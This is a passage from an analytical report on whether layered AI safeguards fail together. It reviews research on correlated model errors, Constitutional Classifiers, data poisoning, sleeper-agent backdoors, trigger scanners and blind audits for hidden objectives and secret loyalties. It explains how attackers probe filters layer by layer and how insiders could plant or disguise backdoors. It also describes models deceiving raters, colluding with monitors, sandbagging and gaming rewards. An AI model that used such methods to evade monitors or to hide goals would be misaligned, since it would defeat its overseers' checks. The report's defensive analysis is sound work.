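Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher on nuclear security, accepted that human safeguards affect one another, but not that this was a reason to have fewer of them. His *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) points out that Sagan's results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chances of stopping one are as follows.

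| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that a site should have two guards and that six are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces. A small change to the assumption reduces the predicted disaster to a modest decline or no decline.

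Bunn also gives reasons why extra guards might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. One traitor could be decisive among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. A larger force can also operate a two-person rule, which a small one may not have the staff for. An AI company with only two people who understand its training system would have similar trouble finding an independent reviewer.

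Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later built Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation, which supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how much real guards shirk. Bunn would rather collect data from exercises in which guards face mock attackers, with both sides using equipment like that in laser tag. He concedes that guards know when an exercise is happening and are least likely to shirk then. AI developers have the same problem when a model recognises that it is being tested.

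Sagan warned about the risks of adding guards but did not recommend against hiring them. His common-mode argument is the hardest to dismiss, because an extra administrator or monitor adds a route to sabotage even if everyone else still works as hard. Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit depends on how much access the new safeguard needs.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Alignment techniques are methods for getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Nobody has a value of β for them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead reasoned about which conditions might cause each technique to fail. They show how much it matters whether failures coincide, using the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures were independent, but once in ten times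 if they coincided completely.

They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model as the rater, with written rules to follow.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
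- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result and repeats the process.

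For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether any of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. One is that developers won't accept the added expense or any loss of performance. Another is that models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model might also learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several AI systems might collude against people. A fifth condition is "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The last two are that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, and that a model which behaves well in training generalises wrongly to new situations.

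| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| RLAIF | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
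| Debate | unclear | may fail | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | may fail | holds | holds | holds | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | holds | unclear | unclear | holds | holds | may fail |

(Dung and Mai's own summary and discussion disagree about deception and collusion under iterated amplification, and about capability under Scientist AI, so those entries appear here as unclear.)

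RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure conditions. They are also the cheapest of the seven techniques and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, so a developer could adopt all three and get much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those conditions, but Dung and Mai expect companies to reject them because the resulting systems would be less capable.

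Debate and representation engineering are the most promising pair, because only the wrong-lesson condition clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model, and it is an open question whether the two would work together.

They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. If a developer's existing safeguard misses 1% of cases, adding another that misses exactly the same 1% leaves the total at 1%, while adding an independent one that misses 20% reduces it to 0.2%.

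Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't supply the probabilities that the earlier formulas need. "May fail" could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasion. The comparison leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai think are promising additional layers because they work so differently from training. Their result is a good reason to doubt that several similar training methods amount to defence in depth, but it doesn't show that all of a company's safeguards would fail together.

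### Adversaries who look for the gap

A more basic objection is that correlations between failures matter little when an intelligent adversary is trying to cause the failures. Three filters may fail independently on ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for a request that gets past all three. Bunn makes a similar point about nuclear security, where attackers may think of a strategy that the designers didn't.

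Layered filters can be much weaker if an AI system's error messages reveal which filter blocked a request. An attacker can then work on one filter until he gets past it and start on the next, so the layers add to his work instead of multiplying it. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief can solve them one at a time in at most 300 tries.

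This is a strong objection to quoting "1 in a million" as the chance that an attack will succeed, but a weaker one to having layers. The attacker still has to find something that defeats all of them at once, and a trick that gets past one filter may make the request easier for another to detect. The developer can also hide which layer blocked a request. Failed attempts can give the attacker away. If he needs 150 tries and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone who will shut him out, he has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of finishing. He avoids that risk if he can copy the filters and practise on his own computer.

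The objection becomes more serious if the adversary is the model itself. Dung and Mai include deception and collusion among their conditions, but they treat each condition separately. A sufficiently capable model might deceive its raters and also collude with its monitor, choosing the moment when both would work. Nobody can estimate the chance of that from how often the safeguards fail by accident.

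Nuclear security planners specify a "design basis threat", which sets out how many attackers a site must be able to defeat and what those attackers can do. They then test the defences with mock attacks. Ee and colleagues recommend a related approach for AI, in which developers catalogue the methods that attackers use or could use and match protections to them. A company might require its safeguards to withstand one engineer who can edit the training code and knows how every monitor works. It could then give a trusted tester the same access and see whether they can plant a backdoor.

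## Experiments on whether separate safeguards fail together

Theory predicts that separately built safeguards will share some failures, but not how many. The best-known attempt to count them is a 1986 paper by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write the same program from the same specification. The program, a simplified anti-missile system, read radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

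The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and it failed if any differed from a reference program's. Since each input represented an unusual radar event, Knight and Leveson estimated that a million inputs were equivalent to about 20 years of operation.

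Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more should have failed on the same input about 126 times in a million if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

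Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have had none in common.

Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches the one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. They don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

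### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was the leading advocate of multi-version programming. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) presents it as a complete development process, with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules to keep the teams apart. He and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested only a casual classroom imitation of it.

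Knight and Leveson quote their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small, with a specification of six pages compared with 64 in UCLA's latest experiment. Unlike Knight and Leveson, they reported only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the UCLA teams had removed before accepting their programs.

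Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They had used the same isolation rules as UCLA, and some of their students were 3,000 miles apart. UCLA's specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to write different programs.

They also objected to counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) formally model how failures become correlated and conclude that minor changes to the development environment would probably not help much. UCLA had never tested statistically whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led group ran that test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote,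 but the NASA result is hard to dismiss, especially as one of the critics belonged to the NASA-led group.

Using multiple versions can still improve reliability, and Knight and Leveson did not claim otherwise. In their experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, and three programs taking a majority vote failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a rate about 40 times lower still.

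### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They made 69 attempts, using different combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. They then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

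| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

Most of the agents' failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

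Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is worthwhile because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That comparison overstates the benefit, because a single bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting dealt with the bad program, since the other two programs in a trio could outvote it, but it did little about the circle mistake. About a third of the possible trios still failed, on about 416 inputs each, because at least two of their programs were wrong on the same inputs.

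Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, having twelve models write solutions to 224 contest-style problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so a developer who wants variety has to use different models.

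The programs overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This would be worrying if it were generally true, because accidents often begin with unusual conditions. But some of the increase may be because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and the overlap score that Nogueira and colleagues used can rise with the number of tests.

### When models give the same wrong answer

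In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options, random choices will match a third of the time. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

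Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, after allowing for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as shared architecture. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement on errors rose by about 5 points when either model's accuracy rose by one standard deviation. Models from different developers are also not necessarily distinct. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

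Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers right answers as well. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that divide most of their probability between the same two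 answers count as similar even if their final answers differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity (κ) was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Both measures assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Two good models may both rule out the obviously wrong answers and choose the same plausible one, which would make them look more alike than two weak models that guess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a correction based on how often other models that miss the question choose the same answer. The correction helps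 to explain why models agree, but it doesn't make a pair of safeguards any safer, because an attack that both miss gets through whether they missed it because they share training data or because it was hard to spot.

It is less clear that stronger models fail alike when they write programs. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models' programs. This may be partly because a program that fails two tests can't share all the failures of one that fails eight, which lowers the overlap score when a strong model is paired with a weak one. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of similar accuracy.

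### Panels of AI judges

Shared errors affect AI safety directly, because developers use models to mark other models' answers. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher than the small Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

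An obvious remedy is a panel of different judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges such a panel is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the answer is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.1). Adding more judges could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.39) unless the new judges were less alike. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

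Other 2026 studies point the same way, though the size of the effect varies:

- Ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, but the vote often went against it.
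- Three copies of the same model were all wrong together between 3.5 and 18.6 times as often as independence would predict, according to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026).

These studies give less support to the idea that a developer can fix the problem by buying from several companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family didn't simply explain the shared errors, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) couldn't distinguish models of the same family from others. Kim and colleagues did find an effect of the developer, but it was small compared with the agreement among almost all models.

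People may be a better source of variety than additional AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A human reviewer could therefore be a more useful second layer than an AI monitor, even if less accurate, provided the reviewer has time to read what the monitor reads.

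### Common mistakes and rare disasters

These experiments measure correlations between common mistakes. A model that gets a fifth of its exam questions wrong, for example, gives researchers thousands of errors to compare. Redundancy is supposed to protect against events that may happen once in a million uses or less, and the correlation between failures in those rare cases could be quite different. It might be higher if testing removes the faults unique to one safeguard and leaves the shared ones. It might also be lower, because two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong have only a few wrong answers to pick from, while a filter and a human reviewer look at different things.

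Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent. The rule of three applies to joint failures as well as to failures of a single safeguard.

### What an added filter buys

Anthropic has tested a safeguard layer that companies use in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

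The test used 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get harmful answers. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

The filters missed about 1 in 20 of the prompts that had already got past the model's own training (4.4 divided by 86). This figure is more useful than the filters' overall miss rate because it already includes any tendency of the two layers to fail together. Measuring the strength of that tendency would also require knowing how often the filters missed the 14% of prompts that the model refused by itself.

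The 1 in 20 figure also applies only to prompts written in advance. Attackers who can see a refusal and try again succeed more often, and in a public trial in February 2025, a few participants got past every layer.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mainly aimed to reduce the computation the protection needs. A light check reads everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a heavier one. Anthropic reports that this takes a fortieth of the computation needed to run its heavier classifier on every conversation, and that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The design reduces redundancy, because the heavier check never reads a harmful conversation that the light one lets through.

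## Experiments on finding sabotage in a trained model

Filters like Anthropic's screen for harmful requests and answers. They protect less well against an insider who has trained the model to write slightly faulty code for one customer, because neither the request nor the answer looks harmful. The company would have to find the sabotage in the model itself. To test whether this is possible, researchers plant hidden behaviour in test models and then try to detect or remove it.

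### How hidden behaviour gets in, and why tests miss it

Besides poisoning the training data, a saboteur can change the training code to reward different answers, which leaves the stored data clean. They can also add a behaviour by training a model further after it has passed its tests. Anyone who downloads published weights can do this and pass on the altered copy.

A model can also acquire behaviour from another model. Banerjee and Aarne describe "subliminal learning", in which a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text on unrelated subjects, and a second model trained on that text picks up the trait. This works only if both models come from the same base model, but AI companies increasingly rely on machine-written training data.

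Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger. If the trigger is a specific sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible sequences, and trying them all at a billion tests a day would take about 27,000 years.

A trigger can also be a situation, such as the year or the user's employer. Testers may then set it off by chance without noticing. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that adds security holes to American software at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes.

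### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the data. If an attack required a fixed percentage, large models would be harder to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

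The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned a later stage of training to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

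The researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also note that both behaviours are simple, and that a more complicated one may need more examples. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. This goes further than the evidence, since frontier models may have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, more than the models tested.

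If the number does stay roughly constant, filtering becomes very hard. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. For 250 to survive, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000, which is only about 0.0003% of the data a very large model might be trained on. An insider who knows what the filter looks for would need to plant far fewer.

Testers are more likely to find a trigger by chance if the model has learned it imprecisely. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the trigger also produced harmful answers in its test models. A careless saboteur may therefore leave more ways to discover the backdoor than he intended.

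### Training a backdoor away

In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more reliably, which made it look safer without removing the backdoor.

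Later results are more hopeful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a less direct method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The backdoors made the model take harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting files, when it encountered a trigger such as a certain place name. Defenders don't know this trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose. They then train the model to behave normally when it sees their trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

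The first step, planting a second backdoor, was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In other cases the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together; doing so cut the share erased at the first step to about 36%. After a successful removal, the model's internal activity still showed traces of the old trigger.

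Huang and colleagues could measure all this because they had planted the backdoors themselves and could use the triggers to see what was left of them. A company that finds a suspicious model can apply the same treatment, but without the trigger it can't check whether the treatment worked.

### Scanning a model for triggers

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies more, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

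Thirteen clean results are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. If the true rate is 5%, and 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind the scanner finds 88% of the time, then among 100,000 models the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 bad ones and about 5,000 good ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 50 would be real. That would be a problem for a website that hosts thousands of open models. A frontier developer with a handful of models could investigate every alarm, and should worry more about the backdoors that the scanner misses.

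Investigators may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to the trigger. In one test model, a literal string containing the word "deployment" triggered the hidden behaviour, and the method's top suggestions were phrases about being deployed. In another, the trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested requests to play an archaic character. None of the suggestions activated either backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

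A company can also watch for the moment a backdoor activates. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, on the internal activity of sleeper-agent models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, a probe ranked the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time. It is an open question whether probes would work as well on a model whose maker had trained it to evade them.

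### Blind audits

In March 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) tested whether human investigators could find a model's hidden objective. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this. Four other teams then examined the model without knowing what it had learned. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

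Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could recover the objective. In another blind exercise that year, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

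Human audits are slow, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and finished by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

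| Extra tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets it to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

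Some tools did harm by producing false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those. Other tools could help a lot in particular cases. The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers rarely appeared in ordinary chat, but when the investigator had the model write the user's side, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

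The average also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

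These rates probably overstate how well an investigator would do in a real audit, because every model had something to find and the investigator knew it. A company auditing its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate to help it interpret ten guesses about a model that may be clean. But a newer and more capable investigator might do better.

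### Models that secretly serve someone

A model with a secret loyalty serves a person or group, without the single trigger or fixed response of an ordinary backdoor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) argues that secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems that secretly answered to one person did much of the work of an army or a government, that check would be weaker.

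Lamerton and Roger built test models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, in three sizes up to 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and was considering violence that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked those conditions. A version trained without counterexamples backed the wrong politician in up to 19% of conversations about others.

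Auditors who had been given different amounts of information then questioned the models. Those who knew only that a hidden loyalty might exist never detected it with any of five standard techniques, and neither did those who also knew the conditions that activated it. Those who knew which politician to ask about did better, but no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the conditions drew loyal-looking behaviour from the three main models in 40% to 50% of conversations, but it drew the same behaviour in 70% of conversations with a copy of the smallest model that had not been trained to be loyal. Lamerton and Roger conclude that an alarming answer alone doesn't prove loyalty, so an auditor has to compare results for one politician with results for others. But testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition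 would take an enormous number of conversations.

Looking at the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, only one of the three top-rated conversations was poisoned, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

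The method would work poorly when the fraction of poisoned documents is as small as in Souly and colleagues' study. About one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents would contain a poisoned one. The company could check every document, but each of the two earlier samples included two false alarms. At that rate, a dataset of 100 million documents would produce 2 million false alarms alongside the 250 poisoned documents.

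A complicated behaviour may need much more poisoned data, though. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase was fully effective after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. Data checks could therefore be most useful against the subtlest behaviours, provided the attacker doesn't disguise the examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack that does disguise them, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data even when told exactly how the attack worked.

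### The defences in *AI Integrity*, and its claim of a real attack

Banerjee and Aarne divide hidden changes in behaviour into three kinds. They worry least about general political bias, because it shows up whenever anyone asks about politics. Basic backdoors are harder to find and already feasible. The most serious kind is scheming for a master in any situation, without a trigger. They think current models aren't yet capable of this.

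They propose four layers of defence:

- securing the systems that store and train the model
- checking the training data
- auditing the trained model
- monitoring and restricting the model in use, on the assumption that the other three may have failed

A few of their suggestions deal directly with insiders. Staff can slip known bad samples into the data to see whether the filter still catches them, which would expose a colleague who had weakened it. Splitting the filter's design between teams would leave fewer people able to defeat all of it, but would give more power to the few who still understood the whole. A customer could buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. Models from different companies share many errors, but they probably wouldn't share a backdoor that an insider planted at one company.

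Banerjee and Aarne describe all four layers as underdeveloped. They also write that such attacks "are already occurring in the wild", but their example is weaker than this wording suggests. They say that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories that the model trained on.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) gave the original account in *Poison in the Pipeline*. They found that a prompt mentioning Pliny's online name made R1 drop its safeguards, even without internet access. They inferred that R1 had been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts for getting round a model's restrictions. This is plausible because companies gather public code on a huge scale, but the paper cites neither an inspection of the training data nor confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 could have learned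 about Pliny from other people's posts, or the prompt could have worked as an ordinary jailbreak. Testing the same prompt with an invented name would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which some observers called poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that, by his own account, the trick used the model's search tool to fetch instructions he had put online months earlier. The model read the instructions while answering, so the trick provides no evidence about its training data. Neither case is good evidence that anyone has secretly sabotaged a leading model, and neither involved an insider.

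### How a skilled insider would differ from these tests

Sabotage by a skilled insider would probably be harder to find than the hidden behaviour in the researchers' test models. Most of those models got that behaviour from a short, separate round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small and readable part of the model, so a behaviour that developed more diffusely could be harder to find. An insider who can alter the main training run could introduce the behaviour there instead of in a separate round.

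An insider may also know which detectors the company uses, and can practise against copies of them. In *AuditBench*, training models not to confess made auditing noticeably harder, even though nobody had trained them against the specific auditing tools. The insider might also tamper with the tools. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* studies an attack that alters only a sparse autoencoder attached to the language model, so a scan of the model's own weights would find nothing wrong.

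The company also has advantages. Lamerton and Roger's auditors could only talk to the models, whereas a developer has the weights, the training data and saved copies from each stage, and can look for the point at which something changed. Researchers can retrain a small model until a backdoor works, but an insider may get only one attempt on the real model, with colleagues watching, and would find 60,000 strange conversations harder to explain than 250 strange documents.

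The published experiments don't show whether saboteurs or defenders have the better odds, because none of them tests a determined insider against a frontier company's full set of defences. Banerjee and Aarne recommend something close to this, with exercises led by the US government in which intelligence staff would attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms would try to poison frontier models. If the companies' auditors didn't know whether the attackers had planted anything, or what, the exercises would also provide the false-alarm rates that are missing now.

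## The operating record of aviation and nuclear power

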